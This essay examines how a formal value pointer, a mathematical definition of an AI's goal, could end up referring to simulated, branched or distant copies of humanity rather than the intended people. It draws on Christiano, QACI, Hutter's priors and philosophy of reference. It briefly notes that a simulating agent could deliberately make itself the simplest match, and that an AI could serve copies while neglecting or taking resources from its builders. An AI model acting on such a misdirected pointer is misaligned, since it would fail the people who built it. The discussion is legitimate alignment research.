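# Which copy of humanity a formal value pointer refers to under simulation and multiverse uncertainty

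## What is a formal value pointer, and how can it match more than one humanity?

A formal value pointer is a mathematical definition that sets an AI's goal by referring to particular humans and to what they want or would decide. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, and it is a response to the fact that nobody knows how to write human values down. The general strategy is called indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for instance, what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

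Paul Christiano writes in *Indirect decision theory* that a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a number for how good it is, could probably capture his preferences. But that function is unlikely to have a simple statement, and if it has one, he doesn't know it. So he defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection, and leaves the AI to work out what he would judge. June Ku warns in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* that human values have a great deal of hidden complexity, and that a goal that misses just one dimension of them can lead to very bad outcomes, which would make a rough list of values a poor substitute.

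Referring to a thing takes much less knowledge than describing it. As a commenter on the 2024 post *The formal goal is a pointer* observes, someone can refer to the contents of a closed box without knowing what is inside. The post argues that a sufficiently capable AI will build a good model of human values whether or not it cares about them, so the designers only need to supply a goal that refers to those values. On this view, it matters little that no computer could run the definition from start to finish, because the AI can reason about its result, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number without writing out its digits. The post concedes that if the definition refers to something other than human values, the AI will work that out too and pursue that instead.

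A formal goal contains no words that the AI would have to interpret. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, a post from the research organization Orthogonal, proposes a goal made entirely of mathematics, on the grounds that an AI's concepts change as it learns and a goal phrased in those concepts may not survive. A goal passes the post's test if a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power would act well given that goal alone. One commenter objects that his own morality rests on fuzzy pattern recognition, which no simple formula can compress, so he doubts that a formula could teach an AI to be good. This objection seems fair against a formula for goodness, but it has less force against a pointer, because the mathematics only has to find a person, whose brain does the pattern recognition.

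But then a lot depends on identifying the person, and the definition has to do that without a reader's common sense. A human assistant told to do what the boss would want won't wonder which of several physically identical bosses is meant. A formal definition, however, matches anything that meets its conditions.

### A question in a file

Suppose that on Monday a researcher types a question into a file, asking how good each action open to a powerful AI would be. Next to the question she saves a thousand random bits as a label. On Friday her colleagues start the AI, whose goal is to take the action she would rate highest. She never has to state her values, but the goal's definition must identify the file, the person who wrote in it, and the answer she would give.

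The designers care about the researcher, but they point to the file because it may be easier to identify. In the discussion under Orthogonal's post, a defender of the approach argues that objects such as diamonds or strawberries are extremely hard to pick out in a way that survives a change of physics, while a statistically unique piece of data should cause less trouble. An unrelated stretch of a thousand random bits has a 2^−1000 chance, or about 1 in 10^301, of matching the label. QACI (Question-Answer Counterfactual Interval), which Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson formalize in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, locates a question and its later answer in roughly this way. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, instead refers to a human in a box with a computer.

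A label made of random bits only keeps the definition from matching unrelated data. If the researcher's whole week occurs twice, so does the label.

### Worlds as programs

A formal definition that looks for a file "in the world" needs a mathematical object to represent the world. This object is usually a program, called a world-hypothesis, that generates a candidate history of the universe when run. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, suggests thinking of the output as the data file of a high-resolution 3D film that runs from the big bang to the end of time.

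Such a program can be short. Hutter guesses that one for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill around ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might need only a tenth of that. Running it would produce chemistry, biology and people. He sets aside several problems, including that this physics does not predict the outcomes of random events. An object's description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. On Hutter's optimistic figure, the description length of our physics is about 16,000 bits.

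Many programs could have produced what we see, so the definition also needs a way to weigh them. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, which means that each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, write the total weight of an output x as

m(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p that outputs x and then halts.

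The universal prior m(x) is the probability that a universal computer prints x when coin flips supply its program. If coin flips directly produced a string of one hundred 1s, it would have a probability of 2^−100, the same as any other string of that length. Its probability under the universal prior is much higher because a very short program can print it. Leonid Levin proved that, up to a constant factor, m(x) equals 2 to the power of minus the description length of x.

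The prior has two weaknesses. The first is that nobody can compute it exactly, because no general method can determine whether a given program will halt, so one can only approximate the sum from below. This may be tolerable for a pointer, because the AI is supposed to reason about the definition, not run it. The second is that program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer. According to MathWorld, a different choice changes the prior by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be very large. If one machine needs a 100-bit prefix to imitate another, the factor can be as large as 2^100, and two copies of the researcher whose program lengths differ by 30 bits on the first machine could rank in the opposite order on the second.

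### The second cost

A program that generates the whole universe does not specify where in it the researcher is. Hutter uses an example to show why a theory must include this location. Writing the natural numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) produces an endless string that contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. A tiny program can generate this endless string, but it is worthless as a theory of the world because the directions for finding our record in it are about as long as the record itself.

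His remedy is to count the directions too. He pairs the program q that generates the universe with a second program s that reads one observer's data out of it. Among the pairs that reproduce the observer's past data exactly, he prefers the one with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s). The information in s that picks out particular humans or data inside a world-hypothesis is their location. In a universe like ours, specifying the location takes few bits. If all the stars that have ever existed, perhaps 3 × 10^22 of them, are sorted by date of birth, the Sun's place in the list takes about 75 bits. Picking Earth out of eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person out of seven billion takes 33. The total of 111 bits is less than one percent of even the compressed estimate for the physics.

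Hutter wanted to know which theories let an observer predict what comes next. A formal value pointer uses the same count of bits to settle whom a definition refers to. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) also describes an observer's state as a pair of a possible world and a location in it, and notes that philosophers have tended to put the two on fundamentally different levels. The universal prior instead adds the bits that specify the world to the bits that specify the location, so a match with a short address in a complicated world can outweigh a match with a long address in a simple one.

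Finding the right world, finding the humans in it and reading off their values are three separate tasks, and Ku's proposal mostly addresses the third. It supposes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. It then looks for the decision algorithm that mirrors a brain's causal processes and best compresses its behaviour, read as charitably as possible, and from there works towards what the brain's owner would value on reflection. In the code, the world and the set of brains are inputs to the main function. Ku says in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* that the initial version just assumes the ontology of the world, perhaps from an oracle or from what the AI has inferred. This division of labour is sensible, but if somebody passes in the wrong brains, the rest of the procedure will run on them without detecting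 the mistake.

### Four kinds of copy

The intended humans are the people the designers mean. A copy is any other part of a world-hypothesis that fits the pointer's description of them. Copies can share a history with the intended humans or appear in a different world-hypothesis. Four kinds of copy matter here.

A computer, perhaps one that our descendants build, may run a detailed simulation of the researcher's week. The simulated researcher would type the same question and save the same label. A well-known argument about how many such simulations there might be appears below.

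Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics gives another kind of copy. In this interpretation, the universe splits into branches, one for each possible outcome of a measurement. If two branches separate on Tuesday, both contain the same file from Monday, but by Friday their researchers differ slightly.

A Boltzmann brain is a brain assembled by random motion, with memories of a past that never happened. Hutter mentions the underlying idea that a sufficiently large random universe contains regions resembling our universe or an observer's brain. Random motion could also assemble a drive with the right thousand bits and a person who remembers typing, although nobody typed anything.

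Finally, the pointer could match distant duplicates of humanity. According to the inflation models of cosmology, the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. If it is large enough, and if a region of space can hold only finitely many distinguishable arrangements of matter, then another region very far away has probably gone through the same history as ours and contains the same file.

Simulations are the kind of copy whose number depends on what civilizations choose to do. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take at most around 10^35 operations, which such a computer could finish in about a ten-millionth of a second. Let f be the fraction of civilizations that become able to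 build such a computer, and N the average number of these "ancestor-simulations" each of them runs. If a simulated history has about as many people as a real one, the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is fN / (fN + 1). If f is one in a thousand and N is a million, that share is 99.9 percent.

Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost every civilization at our level dies out before reaching that stage, almost none that reach it run a significant number of such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. The third option relies on a weak principle of indifference, which says that because people can't tell whether they are simulated, your chance of being simulated equals the share of people who are. It also assumes that simulated people have experiences.

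A pointer can go wrong even if no one in the simulation feels anything, because the simulation only has to contain a pattern that meets the definition's conditions. The simulation probably contains the file too. Bostrom expects simulators to leave out a good deal, such as the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, but he thinks they may have to represent computers continuously, down to the individual logic elements.

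So the definition needs a rule for choosing among its matches, and there are three candidates in the literature. A simplicity rule selects the match whose world and location together take the fewest bits to describe. An anthropic measure divides weight among observers or copies that share the same evidence, for example equally. A causal closeness rule favours the humans who most directly caused the AI to exist or who affect what it observes. Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA proposal uses causal closeness by looking for agents that, by behaving differently, could have prevented the AI from existing.

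## What makes one copy the intended one, and when does the choice matter?

An obvious objection is that it doesn't matter whether the definition selects the researcher or her copy. If the two are exactly alike, they want the same things, so an AI that serves the copy's wishes will do just what the researcher would have asked for.

Whether this objection works depends on what the designers use the pointer for. They might use it to extract values from the humans it identifies, to work out how those humans would answer a question nobody has asked them, or to decide whose lives the AI should improve.

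### Reading values off the humans

Suppose the AI computes the researcher's values from her brain as it is on Monday, roughly as in Ku's proposal. If two brains b₁ and b₂ have the same structure, then any procedure V that uses only that structure gives V(b₁) = V(b₂), even if b₂ belongs to a simulated researcher or to one in a distant duplicate of our region. For this use, the objection seems basically right.

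But this holds only if the copies are exact. The description in the example is mostly about a file, and the person near a matching file may have quite different values.

The choice can matter even between exact copies, because some wishes are about the person who has them. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, compares a crusader who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery with a snob who would like to live in a better part of town. The crusader is ranking whole worlds, while the snob is ranking positions within a world. Two exact copies of the snob are in the same state of mind, but moving one of them to a better part of town would not satisfy the other's wish.

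Lewis calls wishes like the snob's *de se*, or about oneself, and argues that no preference among worlds can replace them. He imagines two gods who know every fact about the world they share and want to inhabit only that world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is, and neither cares much. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire. He already had a preference about every fact concerning the world, so the new desire can't be a preference among worlds.

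This matters for a formal goal because a utility function, as Christiano uses the term, assigns numbers to worlds. To turn the snob's wish into such a function, the AI must replace "I" with a specific person. Most people's values presumably mix impartial wishes with wishes that refer to themselves. A parent may want suffering to end everywhere and also care especially about her own children, and the AI can understand the second wish without knowing which children it concerns.

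### Asking a new question

The AI uses the researcher's file differently, by replacing Monday's question with a new one and working out what the file would then contain on Friday. Her answer is a function A(b, e), where b is the state of her brain on Monday and e is the sequence of inputs that reach it during the rest of the week. Exact copies of her have the same b, but each can receive a different e.

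*How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik, 2016) defines a copy of you as a physical structure whose decision-making exactly mirrors yours. Such a copy has the same sensory inputs and behaviour as you for some time, possibly a short time, but generally doesn't share your whole environment. Two researchers who are copies on Monday may no longer be copies by Wednesday.

How likely this is depends on the kind of copy. Nothing travels faster than light, so between Monday and Friday only things within about four light-days can affect what the researcher writes. If a faraway region matches ours out to a little beyond that distance, its researcher will give the same answer, apart from differences due to quantum chance.

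Simulations are less dependable. Suppose the new question leads the researcher to run a chemistry experiment before she answers. If the simulator left out microscopic detail, the experiment might give a different result, and she would then reason from it. The simulation might also end on Wednesday, before she can give her answer on Friday. Tomasik thinks most simulations are probably short-lived, since the computing resources for one long simulation could instead run many short ones.

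Even a simulation that has matched our week perfectly may not be able to answer the AI's question. Nobody typed the new question, so the AI has to consider what would have happened if the file had been different. A computer that calculates the week from physical laws would carry the change forward and produce a new answer, while one that plays back a recording would show the same Friday regardless. Only the first contains a researcher whom the AI can consult, but the two contain identical histories, so a definition that compares only histories doesn't distinguish them.

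### Deciding whose lives to improve

If the AI's goal is to make certain people's lives go well, then which people they are is part of the goal, because helping one person doesn't help everyone exactly like her. If the AI cures the researcher of an illness, her distant duplicate stays ill. An AI that improved the lives of simulated copies could satisfy the definition while doing nothing for the people who built it, or while taking their resources to run the simulation.

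Designers can't entirely avoid choosing between copies by using the pointer only to read values. A parent's wish for her children, for example, is partly an instruction about whom to benefit, so someone still has to specify which children are hers.

### Why more detail does not help

Adding detail to the description doesn't guarantee that only one group of humans will fit it, according to a well-known argument in P. F. Strawson's 1959 book *Individuals*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Propositions* presents the argument using a universe in which two regions have the same qualities in the same pattern. In one region, Sally stands in front of Bill and thinks that he has a stain on his shirt. In the other, Sally* stands in front of Bill* and thinks the corresponding thing. Any condition that mentions only general qualities and fits Bill will also fit Bill*. If Sally could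 think about people only by means of such conditions, her thought would be no more about Bill than about Bill*. But it seems clear that she is thinking about the man in front of her.

Strawson concludes that some reference must work in another way. Sally can single Bill out because she perceives him, as when she points and says "that man". Philosophers call this demonstrative identification. She can then refer to things she has never perceived. She has never met Bill's mother, who has an exact twin in the other region, but "the mother of that man" fits only Bill's mother. On Strawson's view, the descriptions we use for absent things are anchored in this way, mostly through relations of space and time to things we can perceive.

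According to the encyclopedia, if our thoughts would need an anchor in a universe with such a duplicate region, they need one even if our universe has no duplicate. A duplicate too far away to affect us would make no difference to us, so our thoughts would have the same form in either case. The objection that our universe may contain no duplicate is even weaker for a formal pointer, because its designers have to plan for a range of world-hypotheses, some of which contain duplicates.

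Pointing can also be ambiguous. *Transcendental response* (2022), a lecture handout on Strawson, imagines someone who says that Mahler wrote the Sixth Symphony, "that music now playing", when the performance is so garbled that it matches another composer's work. The gesture alone doesn't determine whom he means. Similarly, a designer who points at a desk and says "these humans" could mean the researcher, the research team or all of humanity, so the designers would need a description as well as an anchor.

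A formal definition can't physically point at a copy, but it has one advantage over Sally, which is that a program prints its output in a fixed order. Two identical regions start at different bits of that output, so each has its own address, and a definition could specify one of them. But the designers don't know which address is theirs, because everything they can observe is the same at both.

### Knowing the map without knowing the place

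The designers are now in much the same position as Lewis's gods, who have a complete description of their world and still don't know where they are in it. John Perry had already described more ordinary cases. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry 1979), a man is lost in a wilderness that he wrote a guidebook to. He is standing beside Gilmore Lake and knows that the best way out from there is the Mount Tallac trail, but he doesn't move, because for all he knows he is beside Clyde Lake or Eagle Lake. Then he comes to believe that *this* is the Mount Tallac trail, and he sets off. He would have given the same answers before and after to a true-or-false test on the geography of the wilderness, so long as the test contained no words like "this" or "here".

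Perry calls such words essential indexicals. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. It is essential if replacing it with a name or description leaves a statement that no longer explains what somebody did. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. The belief that John Perry was making a mess wouldn't explain why he stopped and looked in his own cart, unless he also believed that he was John Perry.

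Lewis and Perry disagree about how to describe these beliefs. Both discuss a madman named Heimson who believes that he is David Hume. Lewis supposes that Heimson's head might match Hume's in every way relevant to what he believes. He says that both men then believe the same thing, since each ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, but that Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. Perry would say that they are in the same belief state but believe different things, because one belief is about Hume and the other is about Heimson. On both accounts, whether the belief is true depends on who has it, and a description of what is in his head doesn't include that. A formula could therefore include everything in the designers' heads and still not determine which copies of them wrote it.

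Some philosophers deny that indexicals are special in this way. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever wrote in 2013 that the entire topic is an illusion. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes them and calls Perry's answer to them devastating. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are some, at least in the sense he meant in 1979. The dispute is mostly about what explains people's beliefs and actions. The problem for a pointer requires only the weaker claim that a description without indexicals can fit two places equally well, and Strawson's argument seems enough for that.

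Perhaps the AI could supply the missing indexical, since it will be running at some particular place. Bertrand Russell had a similar idea about human thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held by 1910 that we think about outside objects roughly as "the thing that caused *this*", where "this" is a present sensation. Proposals based on causal closeness would give an AI the same kind of reference point.

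If a distant region contains a duplicate AI as well as duplicate humans, such an anchor works fairly well. Each AI refers to the humans near it, much as Sally thinks about Bill while her duplicate, Sally*, thinks about Bill*. The two AIs take the same action, and both groups of humans benefit. Simulations are harder, because the same output may build a hospital in one place and only change numbers in a simulator's computer in another. An AI that can't tell which situation it is in still has to judge what its action will do.

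### Reference by causal contact

Hilary Putnam offers a more general reason to think that the designers' words are about the people around them. In *Brains in a vat*, he describes an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The resemblance doesn't make the track a picture of Churchill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states the principle behind Putnam's argument as a causal constraint: a term refers to an object only if the two have an appropriate causal connection.

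Putnam applies this to people who have always been brains in a vat, whose experiences come from a computer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* explains, he thinks they couldn't mean trees by "tree", because no real tree has affected their use of the word.

The same constraint would give "these humans" a fairly definite meaning. The designers have met, read and talked to people in their own surroundings. They have had no contact with a distant duplicate of the research team, so their words don't refer to it, however similar it is. Their words also don't refer to a simulation that their descendants will run someday. The designers causally influence that simulation, but the simulated people had no part in how the designers learned to use their words.

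A definition that only compares patterns has no such link to its subject. It selects by resemblance, and as Putnam's ant illustrates, one thing can resemble another without referring to it. The designers could try to put the causal condition into the mathematics, but they would have to say exactly what makes a causal connection "appropriate", which the constraint leaves open.

David Chalmers's view of simulations implies that if our world is one, the designers' phrase "these humans" still refers to us, rather than to nothing or to some original humans outside. He argues that people who have always lived in a simulation are mostly right about their surroundings. When they say that there is a tree in the garden, they refer to a tree in their own world, and what they say is true, even though that tree ultimately consists of computation.

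So the intended copy need not be the original. If Chalmers is right, a designer who guards against simulations by requiring that the humans be unsimulated would exclude the intended humans in exactly those world-hypotheses where they are simulated. The pointer might then select their originals or unrelated copies instead.

A paper also called *Brains in a Vat* argues that Putnam's theory, together with certain assumptions in his argument, implies that we cannot know what we mean or think. This objection may matter to designers. If reference depends on causes outside their heads, they can use the phrase "these humans" without being able to specify mathematically which physical objects it refers to. This may not bother them in conversation, but a formal pointer needs that specification.

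### The view that we are all our copies

So far, the argument has assumed that the researcher is one of the copies and doesn't know which. But if many researchers have the same evidence and make the same decisions, perhaps she shouldn't think of herself as any single one. "We" would then refer to all the copies, and the designers wouldn't have a unique group of intended humans to find.

Tomasik discusses this view when he asks whether altruists should focus on the very long-term future if most of their copies are in short-lived simulations. Suppose there is one unsimulated Earth and 999 simulated ones that will end soon. If the researcher is one person at an unknown place, and each place is equally likely, she has a one in a thousand chance of being where her actions can shape the far future. If she is all thousand people, whatever she decides happens a thousand times. Helping a neighbour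 helps a thousand neighbours, and one of those decisions certainly affects the far future. Tomasik notes that, on this view, the simulation hypothesis increases our probable influence, especially through short-term actions.

I think this should read as a serious alternative for designers because it fits how several people make a choice they are bound to make together.

Exact copies of the designers all choose the same definition, so none of them can write a pointer for only one place.

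The group may be smaller than it first appears, because it includes only those who share the designers' evidence. A simulator reconstructing the researcher's week from incomplete records would have to guess her thousand random bits, and would almost certainly get them wrong.

Taking the pointer to refer to every copy of humanity changes little if the AI is only reading humanity's values. If the AI asks a new question, the copies diverge as they receive different inputs, and over time they may give different answers. If the AI is choosing whom to benefit, every copy has a claim to be considered, so the AI needs rules for counting copies and combining their wishes.

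The view also fits badly with some ordinary desires. Lewis discusses Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac who is lost in a library and wants to get out. Some possible worlds contain several people who match everything Lingens believes about himself, and only some of them escape. Lewis says that Lingens wants to be one of those who escape in such a world. If Lingens were all of them, he could not want that. He could only want, say, as many of them as possible to escape, which isn't obviously the same desire.

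Whether a pointer succeeds depends partly on what its designers consider themselves to be. A pointer that selects a distant duplicate misses them if they think of themselves as people at one place, but selects only some of them if they identify with all their copies.

### Value outside our universe

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI alignment, suggests that most of the value we can achieve may come from our actions' effects in much larger universes that simulate ours, where far more computation is possible. This could matter more than the choice among copies. He offers it as one example of the possibilities to which he gives substantial probability, and doesn't claim to have shown that it's true.

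If he is right, a goal that covers only the lives of people in our universe could leave out most of what is at stake, even if it refers to exactly the right people. If the AI instead uses the pointer to learn what the intended humans value, or would conclude after reflection, they might decide that the larger universe matters enormously, or that it doesn't matter to them at all. Designers who write the list of beneficiaries into the goal have to decide whether the larger universe matters before anyone has had the chance to think it through.

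## Does the simplest description pick out the intended humans?

Paul Christiano's 2012 formalization of indirect normativity uses simplicity to identify the person it refers to. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. But as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

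### A person in a box

The proposal combines two ideas. The first, as Christiano describes it in the discussion thread *What is paul-boxing?*, is to put a human in a box and build "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". The second, which he calls explicit extrapolation, is to define the goal by what that person would actually do in a favourable environment.

Suppose the researcher from the earlier example spends a week in a closed room with a screen and a keyboard. At step i the screen shows her xᵢ and she types yᵢ. A model M is a program that takes everything shown so far and returns what she types next. The proposal selects

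M* = the shortest M for which M(x₁, …, xᵢ) = yᵢ at every step of the record.

The designers then use mathematics again to describe an imaginary environment that gives M* vast computing power and plenty of time. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarizes the idea, the modelled brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good, and its conclusion becomes the AI's utility function.

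That essay objects that every simplification in the model is a hidden ethical choice. Hunger makes its author less charitable, which may be a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to go hungry also seems to be part of what makes people care about each other. Under Christiano's rule, M* is the shortest program, so nobody has to decide this by hand. This answers the objection only if the shortest program contains a person with the relevant parts intact.

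Another worry is that minds are fragile, so a slightly wrong model might reason very badly. Christiano replies that this makes a person easier to specify precisely, because a wrong model soon makes a wrong prediction and the observations rule it out. He seems right about models that behave differently from the researcher during the week. But a program can reproduce her typing perfectly without containing anything like her mind, and the observations would not rule it out.

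The crudest such program is a table of everything she typed. *Information content of the brain* (Hal 1999), a mailing-list message, cites Ralph Merkle's estimates that the synapses of the cerebral cortex hold about 10^13 bits, while long-term memories might take only 10^9. If the researcher typed ten bits of information per second for 70 years without a break, she would produce about 2 × 10^10 bits. A table of her typing would be 500 times shorter than a list of her synapses, though longer than a model that needed only 10^9 bits. But the table would be useless, because it has no entry for a question that nobody asked her.

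### A universe as a model of a person

A program that generates the whole universe may be shorter than either the table or the brain. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists four ways to predict what a human types next. A program could simulate the human and her surroundings, the entire Earth, or the entire universe from the beginning of time. It could also simulate a different universe that has some reason to simulate ours, and read off what the human types in that inner simulation. The universal prior ignores how long a program runs, so it doesn't penalize the last two for having to simulate billions of years before the human types anything.

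Hal argues that a program simulating the whole universe can be shorter than one simulating only a brain. The brain-only program has to store everything the person senses, which he estimates at about 5 × 10^8 bits per second, or 10^18 bits over a lifetime. The universe program computes this input from the laws of physics, which he thinks might fit in a few megabytes or even kilobytes. Christiano's box reduces how much the brain-only program has to store, since the record supplies what was on the screen, but the program still has to store the researcher's other sensations, such as the sound of the ventilation and the taste of her lunch.

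Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, points out that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a human's behaviour will consist mostly of that description. Designers who asked for a model of a person would then get a model of physics, plus instructions for locating a keyboard within it.

If the directions lead to the right room, the program does contain the researcher, including her hunger, so this isn't a failure in itself. But the program may not let the AI consult her.

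One possible program generates our universe, finds her keyboard and prints what she typed at each step. It can ignore its inputs because the history it generates already includes the right questions on her screen. Given a new question, it prints whatever she typed next in real life. It is shorter than a program that responds to its inputs, since it needs no instructions for changing what the screen shows.

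The designers could fix this particular problem by showing her random bits and asking her to type them back. If the bits come from a quantum process that the laws of physics don't determine, the program that ignores its inputs has to store them, while the responsive program receives them as input. If the instructions for changing the screen take 200 bits, a test with 1,000 random bits would leave the responsive program 800 bits shorter than the other.

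The proposal also needs the researcher to reflect for centuries, but she goes home at the end of the week, and a program that reads her keyboard will go on reading it after she has left. The record contains no evidence about what happens after it stops, so the shortest program does not need instructions that keep her at the desk.

In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano says that later ideas have mostly superseded the box and that it was never really necessary. He recommends against specifying values through a definition of a human mind. A weak description of people can support an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", along with advice to ask them when the time comes, and he thinks such targets are much less fragile. This seems a real improvement in how the AI learns what people want, but it still leaves open which people the AI should ask.

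### What a location costs

If the model is a universe plus directions, the simplicity rule has to compare directions as well as laws. Hutter's total counts the bits in both, so a theory can shorten one by lengthening the other. He compares the old Earth-centred model of the heavens with the newer Sun-centred one. The newer model has simpler laws, but we observe the planets from a moving Earth, so it needs an extra calculation to reproduce what astronomers see. If both models were perfectly accurate, the newer one would be better only if its laws saved more bits than the extra calculation adds.

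His estimate of 111 bits for finding one person depends on the program already having lists of stars, planets and people to count through. The program could use coordinates instead, but specifying a position in the visible universe to the nearest centimetre and a time to the nearest millisecond takes about 360 bits. Even with exact coordinates, the program would need a way to turn the state of the matter at that spot into the letters on a keyboard.

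*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a post on how an agent should reason about a universe that contains it, calls such a translation a bridge rule and estimates that the rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. Hutter calls the penalties for location tiny. The two estimates are compatible because Hutter's covers choosing a person from a list but not making the list. For a pointer, the total number of bits matters. If the bridge rule takes up most of them, a world that stores the researcher's typing in a convenient format could have a shorter total description than a world with simpler laws.

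Randomness adds many more bits. If a theory gives the observed data o the probability P(o), Hutter adds |log₂ P(o)| bits for the outcomes that the theory leaves to chance. A million fair coin flips add a million bits. Quantum events make this term enormous, but he notes that bits which none of the competing theories can predict add the same amount to each of them. A simulation that matches our history has to reproduce the same chance outcomes, so these bits may largely cancel when the rule compares the researcher with her simulated copy. In a many-worlds theory, the chance outcomes become part of the location, which raises the question of how to count branches.

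### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two programs reproduce the researcher's record exactly. The first generates our universe and finds her in it. The second generates a universe with simpler laws, finds a computer there, and finds a simulated researcher inside the computer. That universe might resemble Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule and can in principle carry out any computation. The bit counts below are invented and far smaller than realistic ones, but only the difference between the totals affects the result.

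| | Our universe | A universe that simulates ours |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 500 | 450 |
| Finding the computer | 0 | 60 |
| Finding the humans | 400 | 380 |
| Total | 900 | 890 |

The second program is 10 bits shorter, so it gets 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the first. If these are the only two candidates, the simulated researcher has 99.9 percent of the total weight.

Hutter gives a counting argument for this factor. Among all programs up to some large length L, about 2^(L−890) behave like a program whose first 890 bits determine its behavior, because any padding can follow those bits. Only about 2^(L−900) behave like a program that needs 900 bits, so the first kind is 1,024 times as common. To turn this ratio into a probability about where we are, Hutter assumes that every computable universe exists and that we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any of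 the programs. He calls this the universal self-sampling assumption and uses it to prove a version of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits.

Hutter's purpose is prediction, so choosing the 890-bit program would do no harm as long as the two universes keep producing the same observations. But a pointer that used this program would refer to data in another universe's computer instead of the people who built the AI.

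The designers can weigh all the programs that fit, as Hutter suggests for a different reason, instead of taking only the shortest. The intended humans then keep about a tenth of a percent of the weight instead of none. They could outweigh the simulated researcher if enough programs led to them. For example, if 2,048 different 900-bit programs led to them and only one 890-bit program led to her, they would have twice her weight, although a rule that took only the shortest program would still select her.

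The example also depends on a suspiciously low number of bits for finding the simulation in the other universe. The second program never states our laws of physics, which take 500 bits, so finding the simulation must take fewer bits than describing what it simulates. Suppose the computer there runs every possible program. Picking out the one that generates our universe would then take about 500 bits, and finding the researcher in it another 400, so the total would be 450 + 60 + 500 + 400 = 1,410 bits. That is 510 bits more than the program that describes our universe directly.

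A simulating universe needs more than simple laws and a lot of computing power to provide the simplest description of our history. Something about it has to let our history be located with a shorter description than it would take to describe that history directly. For example, it might run very few simulations, with ours among them. An agent who wanted to be found could also arrange this deliberately, which is a separate problem.

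### Changing the programming language

Each total in the table is a program length in some particular language. To see how much the choice matters, let K_A and K_B be the shortest description of a match in languages A and B. If c is the number of bits that A needs to imitate B, and d the number that B needs to imitate A, then for every match

K_A ≤ K_B + c and K_B ≤ K_A + d.

So if one match beats another by more than c + d bits in language A, it also wins in language B. With c = 100 and d = 120, the lead must be more than 220 bits to guarantee this. The 510-bit lead over a computer that runs everything is large enough, but the 10-bit lead might not hold in language B.

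People who use the universal prior for prediction often reply that such differences are finite, so evidence will eventually overwhelm them. This is reasonable if the programs make different predictions. Suppose the wrong program starts with 1,024 times the weight of the right one, but assigns probability 1/2 to each event in a series that the right program predicts with certainty. After ten events the two have equal weight, and after twenty the right program has 1,024 times the weight of the wrong one.

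But the two programs in the table agree about every observation, so no amount of evidence would change their relative weight. Even in the best case, the universal prior converges on programs that predict the observations well, and such a program may describe a world quite unlike the one that produced them. This is acceptable for forecasting, but the initial choice of language may permanently determine which humans a pointer refers to.

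The designers could try to use this freedom to make our laws of physics a single one-bit command in the language. Our universe's total would then fall from 900 bits to about 401, and the intended humans would have a much shorter description than the simulated ones. I expect any serious attempt to include known physics in some such way, but this approach has two limits.

First, the laws have to be right. Hutter observes that no existing theory of the world is perfect and complete, and a program built on approximate laws may fail to reproduce the record. Second, the command shortens every program that uses our physics, including one that finds a simulation run by our own descendants. To favour the original over that simulation, the designers would have to build something about their address into the language, but they can't determine their address from anything they observe.

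### Is weighting by length justified?

There is a strong argument that any reasonable prior must eventually favour shorter programs. At most a thousand programs can have a probability of one in a thousand or more, because otherwise the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Since there are infinitely many programs, every program beyond some length must have a probability below one in a thousand. The same holds for one in a million, or any other threshold.

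This argument doesn't help much with the example. A prior could satisfy it and still make longer programs more probable up to a billion bits, with probability declining only beyond that length. Such a prior would give more weight to the 900-bit program than to the 890-bit one. The argument shows that programs must eventually become less probable as they get longer, but not that this must happen over the range that matters here, or that each extra bit must halve the weight.

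A better defence of the halving supposes that coin flips supply an endless string of input. Each string of a given length is then equally likely to come first, and a shorter program begins a larger share of the endless strings. On this view the prior gives inputs of the same length as equal a weight as possible, and the preference for simplicity is a consequence. But this equality holds only between inputs to one chosen machine, and a different machine turns the same coin flips into different universes.

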